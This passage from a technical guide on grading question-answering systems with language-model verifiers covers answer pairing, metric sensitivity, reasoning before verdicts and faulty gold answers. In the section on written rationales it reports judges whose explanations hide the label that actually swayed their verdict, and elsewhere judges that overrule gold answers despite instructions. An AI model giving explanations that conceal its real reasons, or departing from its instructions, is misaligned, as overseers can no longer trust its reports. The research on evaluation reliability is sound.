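With a correct verifier, the toy questions have the matches `[1, 2, 3, None]`, `[1]` and `[None]`, and the script returns the middle column of the toy table. The script counts repeated names as wrong answers. Removing the repeats from `matches` first merges them instead.

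### Pairing by word overlap

Another approach is to pair the answers with gold answers before the verifier sees them. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, do this for a benchmark of 9,045 questions, each of which has 3 to 10 gold items from a Wikipedia table. Comparing every response item with every gold item could take 100 calls to the verifier for a single question. Their metric, LLM-Judge-F1, needs at most ten:

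1. A script extracts the items from the response, which must be a numbered list.
2. For every possible pair of a response item and a gold item, the script computes ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words they share.
3. An assignment algorithm pairs the items one to one so that the total overlap is as large as possible.
4. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, judges each pair. Response items without a partner count as incorrect, and the script computes F1 from the verdicts.

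One of their examples asks which films won a South African award between 2017 and 2022. The gold items are *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. The response has three of them but replaces *Kanarie* with *Wonderlus*, which was only a nominee. The three correct titles match gold items despite the different order and *Wonderlus* matches none, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. For the 14.6 percent of questions where order matters, a stricter version pairs the items by position, so swapping the first two of four correct items halves the score.

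Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that giving a judge the whole list at once, though simpler, produces verdicts that correlate poorly with human ones. They write that a judge tends to accept the entire list if most of it looks plausible, and so misses invented or absent items. Their main text gives no figure for this, so it is hard to tell how much the pairing helps.

#### The method on toy question 1

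The pairing step appears to miss the match between "Deutschland" and Germany. Once France and Italy are paired, the response still has Deutschland and Spain, which share no words with the remaining gold answers, Germany, Austria and Liechtenstein. In the film example, *Wonderlus* was left unpaired even though *Kanarie* was still free, so items with no overlap apparently never reach the judge. Deutschland would then count as wrong, and F1 would be 0.444, the same as under exact match.

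If the code did pair items with no overlap, the pairing would be arbitrary. There are six ways to assign Deutschland and Spain to the three remaining countries, all with a total overlap of zero, and only two of them pair Deutschland with Germany. In the other four, the judge would correctly reject Deutschland's pair, and the response would lose credit for a correct answer.

This weakness probably matters little for ListQA, whose items are mostly names, dates and titles that are rarely written in a completely different way. It matters more for knowledge graphs, where a response may contain "AUD" when the gold answer is "Australian dollar". An evaluator can compute the overlap with every alias, then have the verifier compare the remaining response items with the remaining gold answers. For toy question 1, that takes at most six extra calls.

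The extraction step is also strict. The toy response puts its answers on one line, separated by commas, so this parser would find no items and the score would be zero. The published pattern requires a line break before each number, so a response that starts with "1." loses its first item unless the code adds one. Any metric of this kind partly measures whether the generator follows the format.

#### Agreement with people

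To validate the metric, human graders labeled 3,313 items from 571 responses by three models. The judge agreed with them on 92.8 percent of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.793. Together, these figures imply that roughly three quarters of the items were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the human graders about that often. Kappa takes this into account and is still fairly high.

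A rule that accepts any pair with a ROUGE-1 score of at least 0.5 takes much less compute and reached 89.3 percent agreement, with a kappa of 0.735. The language model therefore adds less than one might expect on this dataset, again probably because the items are short names.

The F1 computed from the judge's verdicts on each response correlated strongly with the F1 computed from human verdicts (Pearson's r = 0.965). The judge was slightly too strict with all three models. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average F1 of 0.374 under human verdicts and 0.346 under the judge's. A manual check found that 99.7 percent of the pairings were correct. Replacing word overlap with a measure of similarity in meaning changed the overall scores by less than 0.002.

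The average is also more stable than the scores for individual questions. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran graded Claude Opus 4.6's responses five times, the overall score stayed between 0.3465 and 0.3473, but the scores for about one question in seven varied. An evaluator can rely on such an average to compare systems but should be careful when using individual scores to identify failures.

### Checking each gold answer instead

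Gupta and colleagues start from the gold answers. Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the question, the gold list and the full response in one call. It marks each gold answer true if the response contains it and false otherwise, then lists any answers in the response that are not on the gold list. For toy question 1, the correct output would be true for Germany, France and Italy, false for Austria and Liechtenstein, and "Spain" as the only excess answer. Recall is then 3/5 and precision 3/(3+1), the same as in the toy table.

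This approach can match "Deutschland" to "Germany" because it doesn't depend on shared words. It also needs no separate parser and can't count a gold answer twice. However, it probably doesn't penalize repeated names, since a second name for Germany is not an excess answer. Gupta and colleagues describe unmerged duplicates as a common failure that lowers precision, so their grader may be more lenient than they intend.

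Precision depends on the grader listing every excess answer. If a response contains 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and the grader lists only 20 of the wrong ones, precision rises from 25 to 33 percent. The finding about judging whole lists is a reason for concern here, although asking for a separate verdict on each gold answer should help. Gupta and colleagues do not report a comparison with human graders. They describe the judge as checking each submitted item against the gold set, but their prompt has it check each gold answer against the response.

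A script can catch some of these mistakes by checking that the output contains every gold answer exactly once and that every excess answer appears in the response. If a separate step has already extracted the items, the true verdicts and excess answers should add up to the number of distinct items.

### How wrong verdicts change each metric

A single false accept turns a completely wrong response into a Hit, so the risk grows with the number of wrong answers in the response. If a response contains *k* wrong answers and no correct ones, and the verifier falsely accepts each with probability *a*, independently of the others, then

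$$\text{probability of a false Hit} = 1-(1-a)^k$$

For a false accept rate of 5 percent, this gives:

| Wrong answers in the response | Probability of a false Hit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

False rejects, by contrast, are less likely to change Hit when a response contains more correct answers. A response with two correct answers loses its Hit only if the verifier rejects both, which happens 0.25 percent of the time with a false reject rate of 5 percent. Longer lists cause Hit to be overestimated more.

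This can distort a comparison between two systems. Suppose both give only wrong answers on 30 percent of the questions, but one gives a single answer each time and the other gives ten. False Hits add 1.5 points to the first system's score and 12 points to the second's. Correcting Hit for the verifier's error rates therefore also requires knowing how many answers each system gave to each question.

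The verifier's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If it misunderstands a question, it may accept several wrong answers to that question, which produces fewer false Hits than the formula predicts. In the extreme case where it accepts either all ten wrong answers or none, the probability of a false Hit falls back to 5 percent.

Pairing answers before judging also lowers the risk of a false Hit. If a question has one gold answer and the response has ten wrong ones, the method of Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran sends at most one pair to the judge. The risk is then about 5 percent instead of 40 percent, though it may be somewhat higher because the algorithm picks the wrong answer that most resembles the gold one.

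Hit@1 uses only the verdict on the first answer to each question, so the length of the answer list doesn't affect it. But it is only meaningful if the generator puts its best answer first. A graph query may return results in no particular order, and Hit@1 then depends partly on which answer happens to come first.

For F1, each wrong verdict that changes *m* by one changes the question's score by

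$$\frac{2}{|S|+|G|}$$

When a question has one gold answer and the model gives ten wrong answers, one false accept raises the question's F1 by 2/11, or 0.18, and its Hit by 1. When the model gives only one answer and it is wrong, a false accept raises both by 1, as with Iris Murdoch. Macro-F1 is therefore most sensitive to mistakes on questions with short answer lists. In Micro-F1, a mistake has the same effect on every question. In the toy example, that effect is 2/13, or 0.154.

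It makes sense to report both Hit and Macro-F1, along with the average number of answers per response, because F1 penalises wrong answers and Hit doesn't. If a system has a high Hit, a low Macro-F1 and long lists of answers, part of its Hit may come from guessing and part from the verifier.

### String-based and model-based scores on real systems

How much a verifier changes a published score depends on the system. In the *BYOKG-RAG* comparison mentioned earlier, scores from the language-model judge were only 0.2 points higher than exact match on WebQSP and 0.6 points higher on CWQ. Each test used 500 questions, so the net differences are one and three questions, respectively.

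The paper calls this test preliminary, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, is the same model that wrote the answers. For another dataset, the paper describes a judge that gives half credit for partly correct results. If the judge also gave half credit here, its score is not a Hit, and the close agreement could be partly coincidence.

GTSQA provides more evidence that exact match works well when the generator can copy names from the graph. To check their test questions, Cattaneo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini each question with the triples needed to answer it, and kept it only if the model answered correctly twice in a row. Of 1,630 candidates, 1,575 passed initially, and another 47 passed when the original wording replaced a paraphrase. Only 8 failed with both wordings. Cattaneo and colleagues attribute 2 of these failures to misspellings or exact match and the other 6 to ambiguous questions.

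Exact match therefore rejected correct answers to at most about 3 percent of the paraphrased questions. This is close to a best case, since the prompt contained the right name and almost nothing else. The finished test set also suits exact match, because the questions that caused trouble are no longer in it.

The main results use Hits and recall, both computed by exact match. The two are close, as expected when 86 percent of the test questions have only one answer. SubgraphRAG scores 78.2 percent on Hits and 74.3 percent on recall, and GPT-5-mini without the graph scores 31.4 and 30.2 percent. But a system could list many wrong candidates alongside a correct answer without lowering either metric. Precision and F1 over the answers would both fall, and a script can compute them from the same matches.

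## Whether reasoning before the verdict makes a verifier more reliable

Researchers use "chain-of-thought grading" to mean two different tasks. In one, a verifier writes out its own reasoning before it judges a final answer. In the other, it grades the steps of someone else's reasoning. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Most evaluators of question answering only need the verifier to judge final answers. They can ask for the verdict alone, as the short prompt above does, or for an explanation first, as the CORE prompt does.

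### What reasoning can fix and what it can break

Reasoning before the verdict gives a verifier room to write out comparisons that take several steps. To accept "7,918 miles" when the gold answer is "1.2742e+07", for example, it has to work out that the gold answer is in metres, convert the miles, and apply the tolerance. It can also go through a list item by item, or check an answer against each rule in the prompt. Comparing "Dame A. S. Byatt" with "A. S. Byatt" leaves little to work out.

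Reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first, because a model generates its output in order. In structured output, the explanation field should come before the verdict field.

A verifier that reasons may also start solving the problem itself. For example, in their swapped-answer experiment, Lee and colleagues took a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* and replaced the gold answer, Shere Khan, with "Bing Russell". The candidate answer was also Bing Russell, so the judge should have accepted it. Instead, the judge identified Shere Khan as the correct answer in its reasoning trace, labeled the reference wrong, and rejected the candidate. Lee and colleagues read 50 traces from cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had overruled the gold answer.

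Reasoning can also make verdicts less repeatable. Two runs may differ in an early sentence and end with different verdicts.

### Tests on short factual answers

The same experiment also tested the judges with the correct gold answers in place, which is much closer to normal use. The judges graded one-sentence answers that contained either the gold answer or a plausible wrong one, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" in answer to a question about what Iceland is made up of. The judges included two sizes of the open model Qwen3, each in a version that reasons first and a version that doesn't. The table gives their false accept rates, calculated from the published accuracies.

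| Questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 12.3% | 5.4% | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 3.2% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| FreshQA (includes changing facts) | 1.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The reasoning versions accepted fewer wrong answers in seven of the eight comparisons. They also rejected fewer correct answers, with a false reject rate of at most 0.7 percent, compared with up to 2.6 percent for the other versions.

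This is good evidence that reasoning helps these models, but the two versions were trained separately, so they may differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues kept a plausible wrong answer only if none of their thirteen judges believed it was correct. In a real evaluation, the verifier will sometimes make the same mistake as the generator, which could raise the false accept rates.

Stronger models have less to gain from reasoning first. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, accepted at most 1.0 percent of the plausible wrong answers but rejected up to 5.3 percent of the correct ones. GPT-5, a reasoning model, made each type of error at most 1.1 percent of the time. It is also newer and better, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

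Asking an ordinary model to reason is different from using one trained to do so. Lee and colleagues replaced the gold answers with either random answers of the same type or plausible ones, and measured how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost under various prompts.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
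| Told to rely only on the gold answer | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Reasoning made GPT-4o follow plausible gold answers more closely, but made it much more likely to overrule absurd ones on the science questions. It also slightly increased the loss from random swaps on NQ-Open and FreshQA. Reasoning helped Qwen3-30B, which was trained to reason, even with random swaps, raising its accuracy on SciQ from 49.3 percent to 85.2 percent.

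Wrong gold answers in real datasets are probably more often plausible than absurd, since they tend to be outdated or incomplete. Absurd gold answers, where reasoning does the most harm, should therefore be fairly rare. Even if they are not, explicitly instructing the verifier to rely on the gold answer is an easy safeguard.

### Small judges gain most

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The task was to choose the better of two responses, usually without a reference answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised average accuracy from 79.1 to 89.7 percent and used 1.8 times as much computation. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below the 50 percent expected from random guessing on two of the four categories.

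In another test, the judges didn't reason but received a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 3.5. This raised the 4B model's average to 85.3 percent, a gain more than half as large as the one from reasoning. The paper didn't test reasoning and reference answers together, but a verifier with gold answers probably has less to gain from reasoning than a judge without them.

Two studies of other judging tasks also suggest that the benefit depends on the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that weaker models became much less stable on hard comparisons when told to give only their decision, while a few strong models held steady or improved. Apollo Research (2026) found that built-in reasoning helped small judges score failures in coding sessions but made almost no difference to frontier judges, perhaps because all the judges already had to write a long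 structured rationale.

### Results from competition mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested whether reasoning brings a model's scores closer to those of human graders on two sets of competition mathematics solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Letting the judge reason freely often made its scores less consistent and did not significantly change its performance. Structured reasoning, in which the prompt constrains how the judge reasons, recovered the lost agreement and often led to higher agreement than scoring directly. The pattern was strongest for models optimised for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1.

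The most reliable approach was a single call that explicitly compared the solution with a reference. It ranked in the top three for correlation with human grades on all five models and came first on three. More elaborate pipelines, including one in which models debated the grade, consistently did worse than simpler strategies.

*Mixture of Graders* compared 13 grading strategies on the same two sets. Direct comparison with a reference was again the best single default on average, but in hindsight a different strategy would have been best for 76 percent of the problems. That figure is weak evidence for choosing a strategy per problem, because it would be about 92 percent (12/13) if all 13 were equally good and differed only by luck. Better evidence is that a small model trained to pick the strategy from the problem and its reference reduced squared error by up to 27.8 percent.

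Elaborate pipelines sometimes help. *RefGrader* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged incorrect proofs in one step but was poor at awarding partial credit. A workflow that first derived a marking scheme from reference solutions agreed more closely with human graders. Here too, much of the benefit may come from using the reference well.

The advantage of comparing with a reference very likely carries over to short factual answers, and a reference-based verifier already makes that comparison. The finding that free reasoning adds nothing is less likely to carry over. Marking a long proof requires judging how serious each gap is, and a judge can reason its way to several defensible marks, whereas there is only one right answer to whether "glaciers" matches "volcanoes". The Qwen3 results also show fewer errors with reasoning. Structure still seems useful, and the CORE prompt already provides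 it.

### RAND's test of simpler prompts

People who advise keeping grading simple often cite *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), by Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It compares five ways of grading open-ended responses on a numerical scale, with a rubric but no reference answers. The simplest puts the whole rubric into one prompt. Others split the rubric into weighted criteria, grade one required item per call, have a model rewrite the rubric, or optimise the prompt automatically. The figures below are GPT-4.1's average errors as a percentage of the scale.

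| Method | Essays | Harmful responses | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Weighted criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| One item per call | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Optimised prompt | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The simple method was best or close to it on every task. But the headline 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error comes from a comparison with weaker models that also had the whole rubric in one prompt, so it reflects the choice of model rather than the method. The table is better evidence for the simple method.

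Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because of their cost, speed and variability, and they did not test the same prompt with and without reasoning. Their results are therefore evidence against complicated prompts, but not against a verifier that reasons. The results are also relevant to grading long lists of answers, since judging one item per call lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3 to 15.5 percent, but made GPT-4.1 slightly worse.

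### How often the same verifier changes its verdict

A judge's verdicts can change between runs even at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at that setting. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to almost 10 percent for the least stable judge. Flips were concentrated in close calls. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, they largely averaged out, and no system went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Two of the other judges often changed their top three or top five systems between runs.

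At the usual temperature of 1, verdicts flip more often. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times, and on average 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority. The median was only 4 to 6 percent, but a few questions with nearly even splits raised the average. On average, 11 votes were needed for the majority to match the 50-vote result with 95 percent probability.

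Both studies used preferences between two responses, often of similar quality. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the responses, so some flips may reflect a bias towards whichever response came first. A verifier that compares a name with a gold answer should flip less often, but neither study measured this.

Voting reduces only chance variation. If runs are independent and a verifier gives the minority verdict in 10 percent of them, a majority of three gives it 2.8 percent of the time. If the minority verdict appears in 40 percent of runs, three votes reduce that only to 35.2 percent. If the verifier wrongly accepts an answer in 80 percent of runs, taking a majority of three raises the error rate to 89.6 percent.

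Agreement between different models has the same weakness. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, but their agreement reflected a pattern shared among models rather than the human judgments.

### Is the written rationale evidence for the verdict?

A verifier's explanation may leave out what actually determined its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) swapped the labels on responses without changing the text. Judges favoured responses labelled as new (2025) over old (1950), and as human-written over model-written, but their explanations never gave the label as a reason. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found a similar pattern across more models, though some open models occasionally mentioned the label. Stated criteria may not explain the verdict either. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*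 (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues found that judges' overall verdicts often departed from their own rubric.

An explanation is still useful for finding mistakes, although a good one is weak evidence that the verdict is right. The trace about Mowgli shows that the judge ignored the gold answer, and a written-out conversion from miles to metres makes an arithmetic error easy to spot. Flaws like these are a reason to check the verdict.

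A more direct test is to change something that should not affect the verdict and see whether it does. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls a judge "cue-invariant" if its decision and explanation both stay the same after such a change. To test a factual verifier, an evaluator could reorder the gold answers or add a model's name to the prompt. If the verdicts then changed more than they normally do between runs, that would show they depend on the order or the name, even though the explanations might never mention it.

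### Grading the steps of someone else's reasoning

Checking reasoning is harder than comparing final answers. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three judges on this task, using 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it looked plausible but no longer followed, for example by flipping an inequality or adding an unjustified assumption. The judges saw either the altered step with the steps before it, or the full solution. They also graded the original solutions, which shows how often they raised false alarms.

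| Judge | Notices the altered step | False alarms on single steps | Notices an error in the full solution | Names the right step | False alarms on full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The detection rates look good, but there are also many false alarms. If 20 percent of a generator's solutions contained an error, only 37 percent of the solutions o4-mini flagged would have one, given its rates on full solutions. Checking steps separately doesn't solve this. The median solution had 13 steps, and at a false alarm rate of 10.4 percent per step, about 76 percent of error-free solutions of that length would have at least one step flagged, assuming false alarms are independent.

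Judges were also poor at detecting missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70 percent of the middle steps, the judges still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it was shown what was missing.

In its explanations, o4-mini used phrases like "does not follow" or "contradicts prior context" when it caught an altered step, and "directly follows" or "a valid next step" when it wrongly accepted one. The accepting phrases probably can't serve as a warning, because a judge would presumably also use them when it correctly accepts a sound step. o4-mini missed more errors in steps written mostly in words than in steps full of symbols, which suggests it may also be less reliable on factual reasoning.

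Factual steps also need outside evidence. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that searches the web for evidence on each step and flags the step if the sources conflict or if it finds no evidence. This works when a person reviews the flags, but a script that rejected every flagged step would also reject true facts that are too obscure for the search to find.

#### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

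Suppose a generator correctly answers "A. S. Byatt", but its reasoning trace gives the year *Possession* won the Booker Prize as 1991 instead of 1990. An evaluator could reasonably accept or reject this response, so they have to choose a rule before grading starts. Otherwise the score depends on who or what grades each response, and an evaluator who has already seen the results can pick the rule that favours a particular system.

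In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 found the conclusion acceptable but wanted the answer to cite the decisive provision. The examiner who gave 7 thought the reasoning supported the conclusion and treated the provision as implicit. Three language models gave 5.5 to 6 points, placing the answer in a category for correct conclusions with acceptable reasoning. The models' agreement shows that they read the marking scheme in the same way, but it doesn't show that the missing citation deserved so small a penalty.

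The wording of the rule matters too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics platform MathArena, reports that minor phrasing problems in the marking schemes often misled its model judges and caused much of their disagreement with human graders. For factual questions, the simplest rule is still to score the answer and the reasoning separately.

### How to decide for a particular verifier

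The results vary so much by model and task that it is worth running a small comparison before grading a full test set:

1. Collect answers that people have labeled as correct or incorrect, including hard cases such as units, partial names and plausible wrong answers.
2. Write two prompts that differ only in whether the verifier reasons first. For a model with a built-in reasoning mode, switch that mode on and off and leave the prompt alone.
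3. Run each version at least five times on every answer, with the settings planned for the real evaluation. Ayyagari recommends five as a minimum.
4. Check the outputs. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) documents models that keep reasoning when told not to, so a "verdict only" version may not be one. The judge in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) must reply only "YES" or "NO", but it runs with the same settings as the generator, so a reasoning model might still think first. Token counts usually reveal this. Also count the outputs without a readable verdict, since long reasoning can hit the token limit.
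5. Compare the false accept rate, the false reject rate, the flip rate (the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict on the same answer) and the cost.

Suppose a sample has 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, and the majority verdicts over five runs give these results:

| | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| False reject rate | 3.0% | 3.5% |
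| Flip rate | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Relative cost per call | 1 | 6.7 |

The cost estimate is based on 250 input tokens, 3 output tokens for the verdict and 300 more for the reasoning, with output tokens priced at five times the rate of input tokens. The increase is much larger than the 1.8 times in Jayarao and colleagues' test, mainly because the prompts are short and output tokens cost more.

Whether reasoning is worth using depends on the metric. If a generator gives one answer per question and 70 percent are correct, reasoning reduces wrong verdicts from 3.9 to about 3.4 percent of all answers. But the reported score moves from 69.7 to 68.5 percent, further from the true 70 percent, because false accepts no longer offset most of the false rejects. The lower false accept rate matters far more when responses contain long lists. For a response with ten wrong answers and no correct ones, the probability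 of a false Hit falls from 46 to 26 percent if the errors are independent.

The evaluator should also check whether the difference could be luck by counting the answers that only one version graded correctly. In this example, reasoning might correct nine verdicts and make four others wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27 percent of the time, so the evaluator needs more labeled answers before concluding that reasoning helps. Until then, the cheaper version without reasoning is a reasonable default for a strong model that grades short names. For a small model, or for answers that need conversions, the evidence favours letting the verifier reason first.

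## Errors that remain when the pipeline is sound

A score can be wrong even when no gold answer has leaked, the prompt is careful and the script computes the metrics correctly. The gold answers may be faulty, the verifier may grade by its own answer instead of the gold one, or, where no gold answer exists, the verifier may share the generator's mistakes. Each error leaves signs that an evaluator can look for.

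### Faulty gold answers

Zhang and colleagues manually checked the gold answers in 16 knowledge-graph question-answering datasets and found that, on average, only 57 percent were factually correct. Their published per-dataset rates average closer to 56 percent. They randomly sampled 100 test questions from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from each of the other datasets. Two annotators who knew the field independently reviewed every sampled question and settled disagreements by discussion.

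The rate was 52 percent for WebQSP and 49.3 percent for CWQ. It ranged from 20 percent for MetaQA, a set of questions about films, to 98.7 percent for FreebaseQA. A sample of 60 can be off by about 12 points in either direction by chance, so the ranking of the smaller datasets is unreliable. Even allowing for chance, WebQSP's true rate is unlikely to be much above 62 percent.

That standard was strict, since the annotators faulted incomplete answers as well as wrong ones, and some of their decisions are debatable. For the question of who has a notable work titled "The Scorpion King", they called the gold answer, Dwayne Johnson, incomplete because anyone involved in the production could count. Other evaluators might well get a figure above 57 percent, though many of the published examples are plainly wrong.

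The table lists the main types of fault and a sign of each that an evaluator can look for in the verdicts or the gold file.

| Fault | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" has the gold answer 2005. | The gold answer is the wrong kind of thing, or nearly every generator fails. |
| Outdated | "Who is the president of Peru now?" has the gold answer Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. | The question says "now" or "current", and newer models do worse than older ones. |
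| Incomplete | A question about the supporters on the British coat of arms lists only the lion. | Several unrelated generators give the same rejected answer. |
| Ambiguous | "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to several people. | The generators give different answers, and several of them are defensible. |

These signs only show where to look. Unrelated generators can also share a popular misconception, so a person still has to check the facts.

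Better gold answers are possible. Using the same procedure, Zhang and colleagues judged 289 of 300 sampled answers in KGQAGen-10k to be correct, although they built that dataset themselves.

### Why a better verifier can't complete the list

In heraldry, supporters are the figures that stand on either side of a shield. The British coat of arms has a lion and a unicorn, but the gold list contains only "Lion". If a generator answers "lion, unicorn", one of its two answers matches the list. Precision is then 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is

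$$\frac{2 \times 1}{2 + 1} = 0.667$$

A generator that answers only "lion" gets an F1 of 1. With the complete gold list, the two scores would be swapped.

A more accurate verifier would reject "unicorn" more reliably, because it matches nothing on the list. Letting the verifier accept it from its own knowledge would correct the precision of the full answer, but the shorter answer would still have a recall of 1, because the script counts only one gold answer. Correcting both scores requires adding the unicorn to the gold file.

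Gaps like this make rejections much less trustworthy than acceptances. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examined five systems' answers to general-knowledge questions. An earlier project had labelled these answers by comparing them with gold lists. When annotators looked up the facts, about 30 percent of the answers marked incorrect were true, while only about 4 percent of those marked correct were false.

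The same paper describes FactForm, a grader meant to compensate for such gaps. It accepts any answer that matches the gold list and checks other answers against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so the answer can't influence it. FactForm's average error on correct answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for a binary judge given only the gold list, but its average error on wrong answers was 0.073, compared with 0.027. FactForm is the better choice when the list is missing many correct answers, but it could be the worse choice for responses with long lists of wrong answers, where each false accept can create a false Hit.

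It takes less work to collect the rejected answers that several generators share, check them by hand and add the true ones to the gold file. The evaluator then has to regrade every system, including any with published scores.

### When the verifier disagrees with the gold answer

A gold answer can also conflict with what the verifier learned in training. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's own knowledge affects its verdicts. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts labelled each of the 1,200 responses three times. The researchers dropped responses without a clear consensus, which left 1,036 for judging one at a time.

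Five of the six models also served as judges. The experts had already graded each model's answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could compare a judge's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with its verdicts on those it had got wrong. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
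|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the judges were little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. Letting a judge write its own reference first did not solve this. With its own reference, GPT-4o's agreement on those questions was 0.13. An expert's reference raised every judge's agreement to at least 0.56.

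A good reference can therefore matter more than a good judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached 0.54 and 0.56 with expert references, while GPT-4o reached 0.46 and 0.16 without them. These scores are not based on identical responses, because the two models failed on different questions, but Krumdick and colleagues report that the small model with references can also outperform GPT-4o without them on the same set.

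*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found similar results when it tested 14 decision models, a cheaper alternative to language-model judges. With a reference, eleven of them scored between 90.3 and 93.4 percent on JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired responses, and were statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus. But the reference helped only when a question had a single correct answer. On tasks about following precise instructions, one small model scored 28 percent with a reference and 50 percent with a checklist.

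The reference also has to be correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across all five judges. Agreement with the experts was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which the experts had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. Much of that last drop comes from judges following the wrong reference as instructed, which makes them reject correct answers.

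Reference answers written by a model can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark and found 15 with a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

#### Following or overruling

When the gold answer is wrong, a judge that follows it denies credit to a correct response. If the judge overrules the gold answer, its verdict may be right, but it depends on the judge's own knowledge, which could be wrong on the next question.

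Graders given a wrong reference sometimes follow it and sometimes override it. In the tool-call experiment in *Judges Follow the Reference*, putting a wrong value in the reference raised acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points on two benchmarks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that graders given a deliberately false solution sometimes scored correct student answers close to zero. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, judges often rejected answers that matched the swapped gold answer.

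The plausibility of the gold answer probably explains much of the difference. Besides the effect of absurd replacements, Lee and colleagues found that famous names reduced accuracy more than obscure ones. When they replaced the gold answer with one that agreed with what the judge had learned in training, the loss almost disappeared. Larger models were not consistently better at following the gold answer. So a verifier may well reject "2005" as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis, but follow a gold answer that is only a few years out of date.

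It is easy to spot a verifier overruling the gold answer when it rejects an identical answer or when its explanation describes the gold answer as wrong. These cases are worth collecting because either the verifier failed to follow its instructions or the gold answer needs correcting. If the gold answer is wrong but plausible and the verifier follows it, neither sign appears, and only checking the gold file will reveal the error.

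### Grading without a gold answer
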